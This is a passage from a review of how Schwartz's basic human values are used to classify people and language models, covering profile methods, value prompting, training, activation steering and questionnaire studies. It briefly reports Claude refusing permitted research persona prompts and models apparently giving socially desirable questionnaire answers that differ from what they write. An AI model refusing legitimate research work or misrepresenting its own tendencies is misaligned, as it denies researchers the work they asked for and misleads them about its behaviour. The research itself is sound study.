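| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

**Highest value.** The simplest method labels a profile by its top value. Ana and Ben get the same result, a tie between benevolence and universalism, because the method ignores the other eight ratings. Yet if a superior's instruction conflicted with their judgement, Ana's priorities would favour her judgement (self-direction 5, conformity 3), while Ben's would favour the instruction (self-direction 2, conformity 5). The label can also change easily, because answering a single item one point higher would break the tie.

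**Highest higher-order group.** Averaging several values makes the label more stable, but Ana and Ben still both count as self-transcendent, even though Ana's second priority is openness to change and Ben's is conservation. The label also doesn't distinguish someone who puts friends and family first (benevolence) from someone who puts strangers first (universalism), because both values belong to the same group. Cleo's highest group is openness to change if hedonism is left out, but self-transcendence if hedonism counts as openness.

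**Position on the two axes.** This method separates Ana from Ben, whose position is 3.5 on the first axis and −3.0 on the second. But if hedonism is left out, Ana and Cleo have the same position, 3.0 and 1.5, even though Ana cares most about other people's welfare and Cleo about her own independence. Each axis measures only the difference between two opposed groups of values. Cleo rates both openness and conservation one point higher than Ana does, so the difference between those two ratings is the same for both.

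**Distance to a reference profile.** A researcher can also compare a profile with one or more fixed profiles, such as a national average or a target for a language model. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each value. Ana's profile is 3.7 from Cleo's and 5.3 from Ben's, so she resembles Cleo more over all ten values, although she shares her top two values with Ben.

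With raw ratings, this measure mixes priorities with how high the ratings are overall. If Ana lowered all her ratings by one point, her priorities wouldn't change, but she would be 3.2 from her original profile, almost as far as she is from Cleo. Centring removes this problem, but even centred distance doesn't show the direction of a difference. Raising Ana's security rating to 6 moves her as far from her original profile as raising her stimulation rating to 6, although the first change makes her more cautious and the second more adventurous.

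The researcher can instead use a clustering algorithm to sort a sample into groups of similar profiles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, estimated the ten values of about 95,000 people from their answers to the World Values Survey. They clustered 20,000 of these people and assigned everyone else to the cluster of their nearest neighbour. They settled on five clusters, named them, and matched each language model to the nearest one.

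The second-largest cluster, with 24.4% of people, is called the "Quiet Conformist", but its three highest values are self-direction, stimulation and universalism. Its members differ from other people in scoring low on all ten values, so the algorithm seems to have grouped them by how high their scores were overall rather than by their priorities. Very different profiles can also match the same cluster. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both matched "Conventional Authority", although they had none of their top three values in common.

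Clusters depend on the sample and on how many groups the researcher chooses, so the same profile can get different labels in different analyses. The other methods also divide a continuum in the theory into separate groups, so two people on either side of a boundary may be more alike than two people in the same group.

### Matching people to ideal types

Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, derive their reference profiles from the circle. For each basic value, they work out an ideal profile, which is how someone who puts that value first should rank the other nine. In the ideal profile for universalism, the neighbouring values, self-direction and benevolence, share second place, and power and achievement come last. They correlate a person's ten scores with each of the ten ideal profiles and assign the person to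 the profile with the highest correlation. If no correlation reaches 0.50, they leave the person unclassified.

Ana's profile correlates at 0.69 with the ideal profile for universalism, 0.62 with the one for self-direction and only 0.38 with the one for benevolence. These correlations break the tie between her top two values. She rates benevolence at 6, but she gives low ratings to tradition and conformity, which someone who puts benevolence first should rank fairly high. Ben has the same top two values but counts as a benevolence type, with a correlation of 0.79. Cleo counts as a universalism type with a correlation of 0.88, higher than Ana's, even though her top value is self-direction. The method classifies people by their whole profile, so the label need not be their highest value.

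Witte and colleagues applied this method to 92,415 people in 30 countries, using the European Social Survey of 2012 and 2014. The classes differed greatly in size. The universalism type ranged from 2.0% of people in Lithuania to 32.0% in Finland, while the power type made up no more than 1.9% in any country.

### Flat profiles and opposed priorities

Someone who rates every value at 4 has no highest value and no direction on the circle. Correlations can't be calculated either, because the ratings don't vary. Witte and colleagues removed 354 such people before their analysis.

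Nearly flat profiles are harder to deal with because they do get a label. If someone answers 4 to every item except one universalism item, which they rate at 5, their profile correlates at 0.53 with the ideal for universalism. That is enough to classify them, because a correlation doesn't depend on how large the differences are. Angles have the same weakness, so a researcher who uses either should also report how much the ten scores vary.

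Suppose the doctor who puts both achievement and benevolence first rates these two at 6 and everything else at 4. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement then both average 5, and openness and conservation both average 4. Her position on both axes is zero, the same as that of the person who rates everything at 4, even though she has strong, opposing priorities and that person has none. Reporting the four group scores as well as the differences would distinguish the two profiles.

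The ideal types don't fit the doctor either. Her highest correlation with any of them is 0.09, with the power type, though power isn't her top value. Witte and colleagues suggest that unclassified people may, like her, give similar priority to values that should conflict.

### How many people fit no type

Yehudai and colleagues cite this research for the claim that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Witte and colleagues found a much lower overall figure, about 30%, in line with Gollan and Witte's earlier test. The share ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel, and was 53.0% in Hungary in 2014. It was generally low in the Nordic countries and above 40% in Russia and Ukraine. This pattern resembles the regional differences in how well the circle fits, though Poland is an exception, with only 26%.

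A person can also have a dominant value and still be unclassified. Someone who rates universalism at 6, power at 5 and everything else at 4 clearly puts universalism first, but their best correlation is only 0.28, because power should then rank near the bottom. Measurement error probably also adds to the unclassified group, since the survey has so few items per value.

The size of the unclassified group also depends on the threshold. Witte and colleagues call 0.50 lenient and expect that 0.80 would leave many more people unclassified. Ana and Ben would be among them. Even at 0.50, some labels will be accidental. Someone with ten random scores would have about a 7% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.50 with a given ideal profile, and each person is compared with ten profiles. The 30% is therefore better evidence that many people depart from the circle's pattern than that they lack priorities.

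When language models are used to simulate a population, the result depends on how many people are counted as having no dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues instruct copies of a model to answer as people who each hold one dominant value, then combine the answers in the proportions found among humans. They try three ways of handling people without a dominant value: leaving them out, dividing their share equally among the ten values, or representing them with a model given no value instruction. In the third version, the uninstructed model supplies 53% of the simulated population. It would supply 30% if the simulation used the overall European figure.

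## Giving a language-model agent a chosen value profile

Researchers who choose a model's values either raise or lower a single value, such as security, or try to set all ten to target levels, for example to give the model the same profile as Ana. Setting all ten is much harder because every value has to reach its target, whereas a researcher who only wants to raise security can let the other nine change.

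For either task, researchers can write instructions for the model, train it further, have a second model rewrite its answers, or alter its activations while it runs. Most experiments so far have used models that answer questions without using tools. These experiments measure what a model writes when given a chosen profile, which may differ from what an agent with that profile would do.

### Value prompts

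A value prompt instructs a model to answer or act as someone who holds a stated value, without changing the model itself. Researchers can write one from Schwartz's theory by naming a value or quoting its definition, as Yehudai and colleagues did for their simulated populations.

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince tested such prompts on GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Their template was "You are an individual who values X, characterised by Y", where X was one of the ten values and Y was three descriptive words. A reversed template described someone who does not value X and used three contrasting words. The two templates produced 20 personas. The researchers took candidate words from Schwartz's own lists and from WordNet, a database of related English words, and used an automatic similarity measure to pick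 the three closest to each value.

Each persona answered the 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR 300 times. The researchers compared the answers with those of a neutral persona ("you are a neutral individual") to see whether the value prompt had any effect. They also compared them with the median scores of 49 cultural groups to see whether a persona held a value more or less strongly than a typical person.

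Every persona moved its own value in the intended direction relative to the neutral persona. Centred scores also differed from the human median in the intended direction, with two exceptions, both for security. The persona that valued security still rated the stability of society lower than the median human did, and the persona that rejected security rated personal safety higher. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not have fully worked, or that people care more about security than GPT does. The second explanation fits only the first exception, because a high human median would be harder for the rejecting persona to exceed.

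The persona that rejected achievement, described by the three words "state, incapable, stupid", failed in a different way. It gave almost every portrait one of the lowest ratings, so it had no clear priorities. The automatic selection produced other strange descriptions, such as "weakness, knowledge, fairy" for someone who does not value power.

The differences from the neutral persona had t-statistics of up to 155. But 300 runs of one model vary much less than 300 people would, so even a small shift can produce a very large t-statistic. The experiment is strong evidence about the direction of the changes in this model, but much weaker evidence about their size.

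Hyland and colleagues also found that the answers depended on how they presented the questionnaire. Before assigning any values, they compared gender-neutral portraits with gendered ones. Feminine wording changed the scores for eight of the 19 narrower values, and masculine wording changed five. They also measured alpha, which here shows whether the answers to related items rise and fall together from run to run. Alpha reached 0.60 for 16 of the 19 values when the model saw all the portraits in one prompt, but for none when it saw each portrait separately. The researchers conclude that the model needs context to answer coherently. A simpler explanation is that nothing links the answers within a run if each portrait is a separate request, so alpha will be near zero however stable the model's average answers are.

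### Testing a prompt with its own words

The PVQ-RR is a weak test of a value prompt because the questionnaire and the prompt describe the same values in similar language. Hyland and colleagues asked the model to rate how well each portrait matched the personality in its prompt, which it could do by comparing the two texts. For example, the universalism persona's description included "unity with nature", and one portrait is about caring for nature. A high rating for that portrait shows that the model matched the texts, but the model could give the same rating and still ignore nature in every decision.

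Avoiding shared words wouldn't solve this problem, because models have probably learned about Schwartz's theory from their training data. The hedonism persona's description was "moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", most of which has little to do with pleasure in general, yet this persona scored far higher on hedonism than the neutral one. The model presumably relied on the word "hedonism".

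The questionnaire can still reveal prompts that fail, as it did with the persona that rejected achievement. It is also more informative about values that the prompt leaves out. Hyland and colleagues mapped the personas by their answers and found that those who valued conformity, security or tradition lay close to those who rejected self-direction or stimulation. The persona that valued power lay near the ones that rejected benevolence and universalism. Opposed values tended to correlate negatively across all the runs. The model can't have copied these patterns from the individual prompts, although it could have derived them from the meanings of the words. Researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether a prompt changes more than questionnaire answers.

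### How strongly, and how many at once

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) scored models' answers to open questions instead. Its prompts combine the definition of a value with one of four strengths: strongly rejects (−2), slightly rejects (−1), slightly values (+1) and strongly values (+2). For example, one prompt describes someone who slightly values the welfare of people they know well, then asks whether that person would give their savings to charity or buy a luxury.

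To score an answer, a judge model ranks it among five reference texts by how strongly each supports the value, and repeats this with other reference texts. The researchers analyze the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives every text a hidden strength θ. The probability that a text ranks first is its exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over all the texts, and the same rule picks the next one from those that remain. Because the reference texts have known strengths, the researchers can find the θ for the answer that makes the judge's rankings most likely, then convert it to a scale from −10 to 10. They chose rankings because direct ratings were unstable. When several models rated the same texts, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48% of cases. Ranking reduced this to 29%.

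Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 questions. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most, while Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, especially when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism. Claude often refused these prompts, but Phi-4 rarely did. In the charity example, Claude declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of those close to them, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money.

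Some values were also harder to change than others. Hedonism could be raised but was hard to lower, and security often started so high that it had little room to rise. Conformity hardly changed in either direction, though a more specific prompt helped. Telling models to reject conformity left its average score at 4.7, but telling them to reject its two narrower values, obeying rules and not upsetting people, lowered it to −1.7.

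When Kim and colleagues targeted two similar values together, the effects roughly added up. When the two values were opposed, models tended to follow one target at the expense of the other. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often lowered one a great deal and barely changed the other. With five values at target strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result, and values with negative targets usually moved towards neutral instead of becoming negative. Conformity could even fall despite a positive target if universalism had the strongest target. A prompt that lists levels for several values therefore can't be relied on to produce them, and levels for all ten values would presumably be harder still to produce.

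### Life stories

Another way to describe a person to a model is to tell their life story. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn 232 answers from each real respondent to the World Values Survey into a story, with instructions to keep every fact. It then used three prompts to analyse how the person would answer a new question, one each for their beliefs, emotions and habits, and a fourth to combine the analyses into one answer.

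The researchers checked the method by having models predict the same person's answers to questions left out of the story. This largely avoids the circularity of testing a value prompt with the PVQ-RR. For 100 simulated people, the best of four models predicted 50.4% of these answers exactly from the stories. The same model predicted 43.7% when it received the 232 answers as a list instead, and 46.5% when it received only the three most relevant ones. The rate expected by chance was 19.4%.

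The story may have contributed little. Without it, the average error rose by 0.002 to 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two of the models gave slightly more exact answers. Removing the three separate analyses worsened the results more in every model.

ValueSim also starts from a person's survey answers rather than ten value scores. To use a story for a chosen Schwartz profile, a designer would have to invent events that fit the scores. Those events would bring in a job, a family and a country, any of which might affect the agent's behaviour in ways the profile doesn't specify.

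### Training on a target profile

In *From Values to Opinions* (2023), Kang, Park and colleagues made an early attempt to set all ten values by training. Their 128 target profiles came from the European Social Survey and were the averages of 28 countries and of 100 clusters of people with similar values. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, for each target.

The training had two parts, both using arguments that other researchers had labelled with the values they express. In one part, the model learned which arguments someone with the target profile would make. If every value in an argument had a score of at least 3 out of 6 in the target profile, the model learned to write "I would say" before the argument, and otherwise "I would not say". In the other part, the model learned to state how much an argument was like itself, using the six answer options of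 the PVQ. A target score of 5.2 became the answer 5 in 80% of the training examples and 6 in the rest.

The table gives the average squared error on three tests, with all scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The prompted models received the ten target scores and the definition of each value.

| Model | PVQ answers | Everyday behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompted | 0.189 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
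| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA, trained on arguments only | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA, trained on questions only | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA, trained on both | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

Training on both parts reduced the typical error on the PVQ to about 0.9 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.9 for ChatGPT. But most of this improvement came from training on questions with the same answer options as the PVQ. Training on arguments alone hardly helped, so the scores partly reflect practice with the test's format.

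On everyday behaviour, the fully trained model barely did better than the same model with a prompt, and the difference was significant for only two of the ten values. Instead of using observed behaviour, Kang and colleagues assumed that a group's value score should match the share of relevant scenarios in which the model acts on that value. The opinion test is more convincing because it compared the models with each group's real answers to questions about politics, trust and well-being. Training helped there, though more on some topics than others.

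### A profile as a point in space

Training a new model for every profile is expensive. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general approach that treats each answer as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of Schwartz's basic values. An answer gets +1 for each value it supports, −1 for each it opposes and 0 for the rest. Training would then move the model's answers closer to a target point, which could come from experts, a national survey or a user's own questionnaire.

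Suppose the target is +1 for security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 for everything else. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how much a hitman costs. An answer that warns against hiring one scores +1 on security, conformity and benevolence, so its distance from the target is 1. An answer that lists prices scores +1 on achievement and −1 on security and conformity, so its distance is √11, or about 3.3, and training would favour the warning.

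Yao and colleagues labelled 5,000 answers to questions designed to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and people with psychology degrees corrected the uncertain ones. A model trained on these labels classified new answers with an average accuracy of 83.2%. Accuracy was 94.4% for stimulation but 63.0% for benevolence, probably because stimulation appeared so seldom that "no connection" was nearly always the right label.

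The 2023 version of the paper proposed this training but gave no results for it. The idea later became BaseAlign, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on scores for its own answers. Jin, Li and colleagues describe BaseAlign as effective but say it needs much more data than their own method (*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, 2025).

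Aiming every answer at one point also treats a profile as if it described a single act. Ana's profile describes her priorities across many situations, and most of her actions involve only a few of the ten values. A model that had to match her whole profile in every answer would have to express benevolence even when answering a question about train times.

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by starting from the values already present in an answer. The main model stays unchanged and writes an answer as usual. One component scores the answer on the ten values, and another turns an instruction such as "more conservation-oriented" into a change to each score. Adding the changes to the scores gives the target. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then rewrites the answer. Training rewarded this model for preserving the original meaning and for producing answers whose ten scores,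 as a vector, pointed in the target's direction.

| Rewriter | Value match | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (VISA) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, simple instruction | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple instruction | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Both measures have a maximum of 1. Training greatly improved how well the rewriter preserved meaning but only slightly improved the value match, and prompted models matched the target at least as well as the trained rewriter. The value match is a cosine, so, like an angle or a correlation, it doesn't measure how strong the values are.

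Chen and colleagues reward the rewriter for keeping the content, so it mainly changes how an answer frames the same advice. If a purchasing agent has already chosen the cheapest seller, a faithful rewrite might explain the choice in terms of fairness without changing the purchase. To change an agent's decisions, a designer would need to apply the profile before the agent makes them.

### Changing internal activations

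Jin and colleagues' method, ConVA, strengthens one value at a time by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It starts with about 100 pairs of short texts per value, written by GPT-4o. One text in each pair expresses the value and the other expresses its opposite.

The two texts in a pair need to differ only in the value they express. When the researchers asked for examples for and against security, the positive texts often mentioned digital and financial matters and the negative ones did not. A steering vector from those texts would have pushed the model towards those topics. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o to rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value while keeping the same setting and sentence structure.

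A simple classifier then learns to separate the two kinds of text by the model's activations. It computes w·e + b, where e is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the text expresses the value. The direction of w serves as the steering vector. ConVA moves the activations along it just far enough for the probability to reach a chosen threshold:

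shift = (logit(threshold) − w·e − b) / length of w

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the classifier gives a probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.9, the logits are −1.39 and 2.20, so the shift is their difference, 3.58, divided by the length of w. If the probability is already above the threshold, nothing changes. A separate classifier, the gate, also turns the steering off for questions that don't involve the value.

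Three people judged answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, and found that ConVA made the target value the priority in 79% to 87% of them, compared with 30% to 43% for a value prompt. ConVA also worked when the prompt told the model to violate the value. It reduced general ability only slightly when the gate was used. Average scores on four unrelated subjects fell from 0.476 to 0.455 with the gate and to 0.272 without it.

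Kim and colleagues had less success with a different version of activation steering, which gave only limited control over Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. The two teams used different models, steering methods and measures, so their results don't settle whether steering works better than prompting. ConVA's large advantage may be partly due to how poorly an old, small model followed the value prompt.

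ConVA was also less successful with power than with other values, and it doesn't set a whole profile. In preliminary tests, Jin and colleagues found it difficult to make a model's texts follow specified weights for several values at once. Adding ten steering vectors together would also cause interference if some of them point in similar directions.

### What the circle adds to a specification

The circle lets a designer predict how changing one of the ten values in a profile is likely to affect the others. Someone who raises security in a purchasing agent should expect conformity and power to rise too, and self-direction and stimulation to fall. They could then check whether the agent has become less willing to question a mistaken order. Comparing the raw ratings with the centred scores would help them avoid mistaking an effect of centring for a real change.

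The circle also shows which target profiles are unusual in people, such as high power with high universalism. Anyone simulating a human population has good reason to avoid such profiles unless real respondents have them, which is why Kang and colleagues took their targets from survey data.

An unusual target profile isn't necessarily wrong for an agent that isn't meant to resemble a person. Schwartz thinks people adjust their values to their circumstances and to other people's reactions, but an agent whose values come from a prompt hasn't done this. His point that acting on one value can have consequences that conflict with another still applies, because an act that takes resources from strangers harms them whether a person or an agent performs it.

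An agent that buys medicine for a relief organisation can serve both power and universalism by bargaining hard with a large manufacturer, because it gains control over resources and helps more patients. If it bargains hard with a struggling supplier in a poor country, the two values conflict. A profile that rates both at 6 doesn't determine what the agent should do in that case. The results for opposed pairs, which included power and universalism, suggest that the model would tend to favour one of the two, and the designer might not know which until the agent had chosen.

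The designer could add a rule for such cases, but should first ask whether the agent needs to value power. The relief organisation wants cheap medicine for its patients, so it could give the agent high universalism and an instruction to negotiate well. The agent would then bargain as part of its task without having control over resources as one of its goals.

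## Reading a model's value profile from its answers and texts

A designer who gives an agent a value profile needs to check whether the agent has adopted it, and someone who uses a model without assigning it a profile may want to know which values it already favours. Both can look at the model's stated profile, which researchers infer from its answers about values. They do this by giving the model a questionnaire designed for humans, scoring text that it writes freely, or asking it to rate realistic responses that human raters have helped link to values. These methods often give different profiles for the same model.

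### How each method works

Researchers score a model's questionnaire as they would a person's. For example, *AI and My Values* (2026) centres PVQ-RR scores on the respondent's average over all 57 portraits.

Deciding what to ask is harder, because it isn't obvious what a model should compare with the person in a portrait. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2024) told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement fitted that style. The answers may therefore reflect descriptions in the model's training data of what its creators were aiming for.

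The earliest way to score free text was to count words. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) used a dictionary of value words to count how often they appear in ChatGPT's output. It compared the counts with human value ratings. It also compared them with how common each word is in English, since a model may write "power" often only because the word is common. Word counts also don't distinguish praise of a value from criticism of it.

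Newer scorers are language models. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics with Large Language Models*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) first have a model break a text into short statements that bear on values. A second model, ValueLlama, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. On 200 held-out examples, ValueLlama was right about relevance 90% of the time and about direction 91.5%. The scorer from Value FULCRA instead rates a whole answer on all ten values at once. Anthropic has also read values from 309,815 conversations with its model Claude, though it used its own list.

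*Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark by Han, Choi and colleagues, uses people's ratings to link texts to values, so no one has to judge which value a text expresses. The researchers paired each of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby with five plausible responses. Then 681 people completed a short values questionnaire and rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking. The researchers linked a response to a value, such as universalism, if people who cared more about that value rated the response as more similar to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30. They found 286 links across the ten values. A model can rate the same responses, and its score for each value is its average rating of the responses linked to that value.

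A judge model identifies the value that a text expresses. Value Portrait instead links the text to the values of people who agree with it, so the two results can differ without either being wrong. For example, people who care about security might like the advice to keep written records of a dispute with a landlord, even if the advice never mentions safety.

### Which values models rate high and low

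In 2022, Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 questionnaires designed for people. In 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each, and compared the results with Schwartz and Cieciuch's international data. The answers from all four models gave more weight to universalism and self-direction than people's answers did, and less to achievement, power and security. A statistical procedure could still tell the four models apart by their profiles.

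Later questionnaire studies have found much the same priorities. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave the PVQ-40 to ten frontier models, which rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence high, and power, achievement and tradition low. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) gave the same questionnaire to Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek and found high self-transcendence in all three.

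The values models express in free text only partly match their questionnaire answers. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and two models, Gemini and GPT-4o, wrote for the same stories. A language model labelled each moral with the values it expressed. The models wrote about security and benevolence more often than people did, and about power, achievement and hedonism less often. The results for power and achievement match those from questionnaires, but in questionnaires models had rated security lower than people did. The task itself may also bring out some values more than others, since a moral warning children not to wander off, for example, expresses security.

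The results of the largest study differ more sharply. Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 versions that varied the economic situation, social norms, risks to the community and the respondent's place in a hierarchy. That makes about 150,000 queries per model, or 16 million in all. They report 31.8 million, which would fit if every model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Stimulation ranked first in nine of the 12 closed models whose top values they list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Benevolence reached the top three only in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

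This disagreement probably comes at least partly from the scoring. The World Values Survey doesn't measure Schwartz's ten values directly, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each question reflects. All five linked the question "how important are friends in your life" to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one sees often, seems a much better fit. A model that calls friends very important therefore scores higher on stimulation. One item can't account for the whole ranking, but it shows that five models can agree on a poor label. The portrait questionnaires are better evidence about Schwartz's values because their items were at least written to measure them.

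### How similar the models are

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the value profiles of any two models correlated above 0.85, except Gemini's, which averaged 0.70 with the others. American and Chinese models gave nearly the same answers. *Lessons Without Borders?* points out that human cultures also tend to rank the values in a similar order, usually with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. Two models could correlate highly just by following that order.

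Comparing the models' spread with that of people is more informative. *Knowing But Not Doing* mapped profiles from 47 people and ten models, and found that the people covered a broad area while the models formed two compact clusters. Each model contributed five points, which makes tight clusters more likely. Zhang and colleagues also found that closed models lay close together and far from the average person, at a mean distance of 0.98 compared with 0.53 for people. But they didn't centre the scores, so a model that rates everything highly would also appear far from the average.

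How a model's values correlate may depend more on its size than on the company that made it. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, compared these correlations across models, using a list of values that includes privacy and respect. Large models from different families resembled one another more than small models from the same family did.

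### Option order, wording, language and role

Models sometimes choose an answer because of its position. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of responses in both orders. Position affected all 18 models that gave enough usable answers, with ten leaning towards the first option and eight towards the second. The typical bias was only about two percentage points, but the largest was 16. Averaging over both orders removes most of this problem but requires twice as many queries.

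Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Some of the questionnaires contain reversed items, so agreeing with one statement should mean disagreeing with another. Scores on the two kinds of item correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in models (0.61 to 0.81). A portrait questionnaire has no reversed items, so it can't reveal this tendency, which would also raise Cronbach's alpha. The tendency is a good reason to prefer centred scores for models.

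Small changes in wording seem to affect models' answers less than changes in the situation described. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues slightly rephrased their instructions and got very similar answers. But when Zhang and colleagues gave models a scenario with pressure from social norms, the scores for eight of the ten values changed significantly. Across all their scenarios, power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Asking models to reason first had a smaller effect, and the largest increase was 0.056 for hedonism, on a scale from 0 to 1.

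The most systematic test of stability uses two dimensions from the work of Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel instead of Schwartz's values. One runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and scored each model by the share of its choices that were secular or emancipative. The scenarios covered seven topics and four roles, in which the model gave advice, acted as an agent, chose on a person's behalf, or judged someone else's behaviour.

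Average scores differed by 0.22 between roles and 0.21 between topics, more than a fifth of the scale. The order of the models was steadier. Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking is the same in every role and averages 0.25 for four random rankings, was 0.74 for emancipation but only 0.51 for secular values. Some models were much more sensitive to role than others. DeepSeek v3.2's score changed by 0.07 when it acted as an agent instead of an adviser, while that of GigaChat 2 Max, a Russian model, changed by 0.46. A profile measured by asking for advice could therefore be a poor guide to how some models behave as agents.

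Option order could explain part of this stability. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed, and the choice that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role. They had checked for order effects in a pilot and found no substantial ones, but they did not record the pilot's size.

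Translating the scenarios into Russian changed scores by only 0.03 on average, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had even less effect. An earlier study by the same group had found that the language often affected answers more than the choice of model did. The researchers think those answers were easier to sway because the study used brief questions about attitudes instead of detailed scenarios.

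The models' stability across roles can be roughly compared with people's stability over time. Didenko and colleagues cite figures from Kovač and colleagues' 2024 work on the stability of models' values, which put the correlation in people's rank order at 0.57 between ages 10 and 12 and at 0.66 between ages 20 and 28. The models' rank order correlated between roles at 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. A change of role therefore changed the models' order on secular values more than eight years of early adulthood change people's order. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of stability and change in nine models across five contexts, with an average W of 0.66, though they studied emotions and personality traits.

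### Do questionnaires predict what models write?

A model could answer a questionnaire consistently and still write quite different things in conversation. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, using eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. They gave each model the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, then measured how likely it was to write each response in Value Portrait.

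A model assigns every possible response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Song and colleagues use the natural logarithm of that probability, so a response with a log-probability of −40 is about 148 times as likely as one at −45. For each value, they average the log-probabilities of the responses linked to it within each scenario, then average across scenarios. Ranking the ten averages gives a profile that doesn't depend on the model's answers about itself.

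| Test | PVQ-40 | Response probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the PVQ-21 profile | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Variation between items explained by their value (expected by chance) | 53% (23%) | 4% (4%) |
| Models' success at recognising which value an item measures (F1, maximum 1) | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Match between the effect of demographic personas and real human differences (cosine) | 0.60 | −0.03 |

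The two questionnaires largely agreed with each other but not with the response probabilities. The rank correlation between the PVQ-40 and the probabilities averaged 0.31, ranging from −0.08 for one Qwen model to 0.72 for another. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower by response probability than on the PVQ-40.

Song and colleagues think models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially desirable answer. To test this, they rewrote the items to make the value less obvious. Answers to items for the same value became less consistent, and the explained variation fell from 53% to 43%, but this happened in only five of the eight models and could be chance (p = 0.078). Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the explained variation from 42% to 61% for the original items but left it at 45% for the rewritten ones, which also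 fits their explanation.

The personas were instructions to answer as, for example, a young, old, left-wing or right-wing person. They changed questionnaire answers much as one would expect from European Social Survey data. They also changed the response probabilities, but in directions unrelated to the human differences. A questionnaire may therefore be misleading as a check on a value prompt, although the personas left the model to infer values that a value prompt would name.

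The study is strong evidence that consistent questionnaire answers needn't reflect a consistent tendency in what a model writes. It is weaker evidence that response probabilities give the truer profile, because the probability of a response depends on its length, style and vocabulary as well as its values. Song and colleagues found that the gap remained after correcting for length, but other differences of style could still hide a real preference. They also showed that people's questionnaire profiles predict which Value Portrait responses they identify with, which suggests that the two instruments measure related things. But those people rated the responses, whereas the models' scores came from the probability of writing them. Comparing the models' own ratings of the responses with their questionnaire answers would have been a closer parallel. All five creators of Value Portrait are among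 the study's six authors, so a test with independently written responses would be valuable.

### How the profile depends on the task and the scorer

Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 open models, 15 of which had no instruction tuning, on three tasks using the same 5,144 situations from four collections, including Value Portrait. The models rated each response separately, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice. It then preferred a different response in all eight comparisons, and its own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three results would give a profile that matches none of them.

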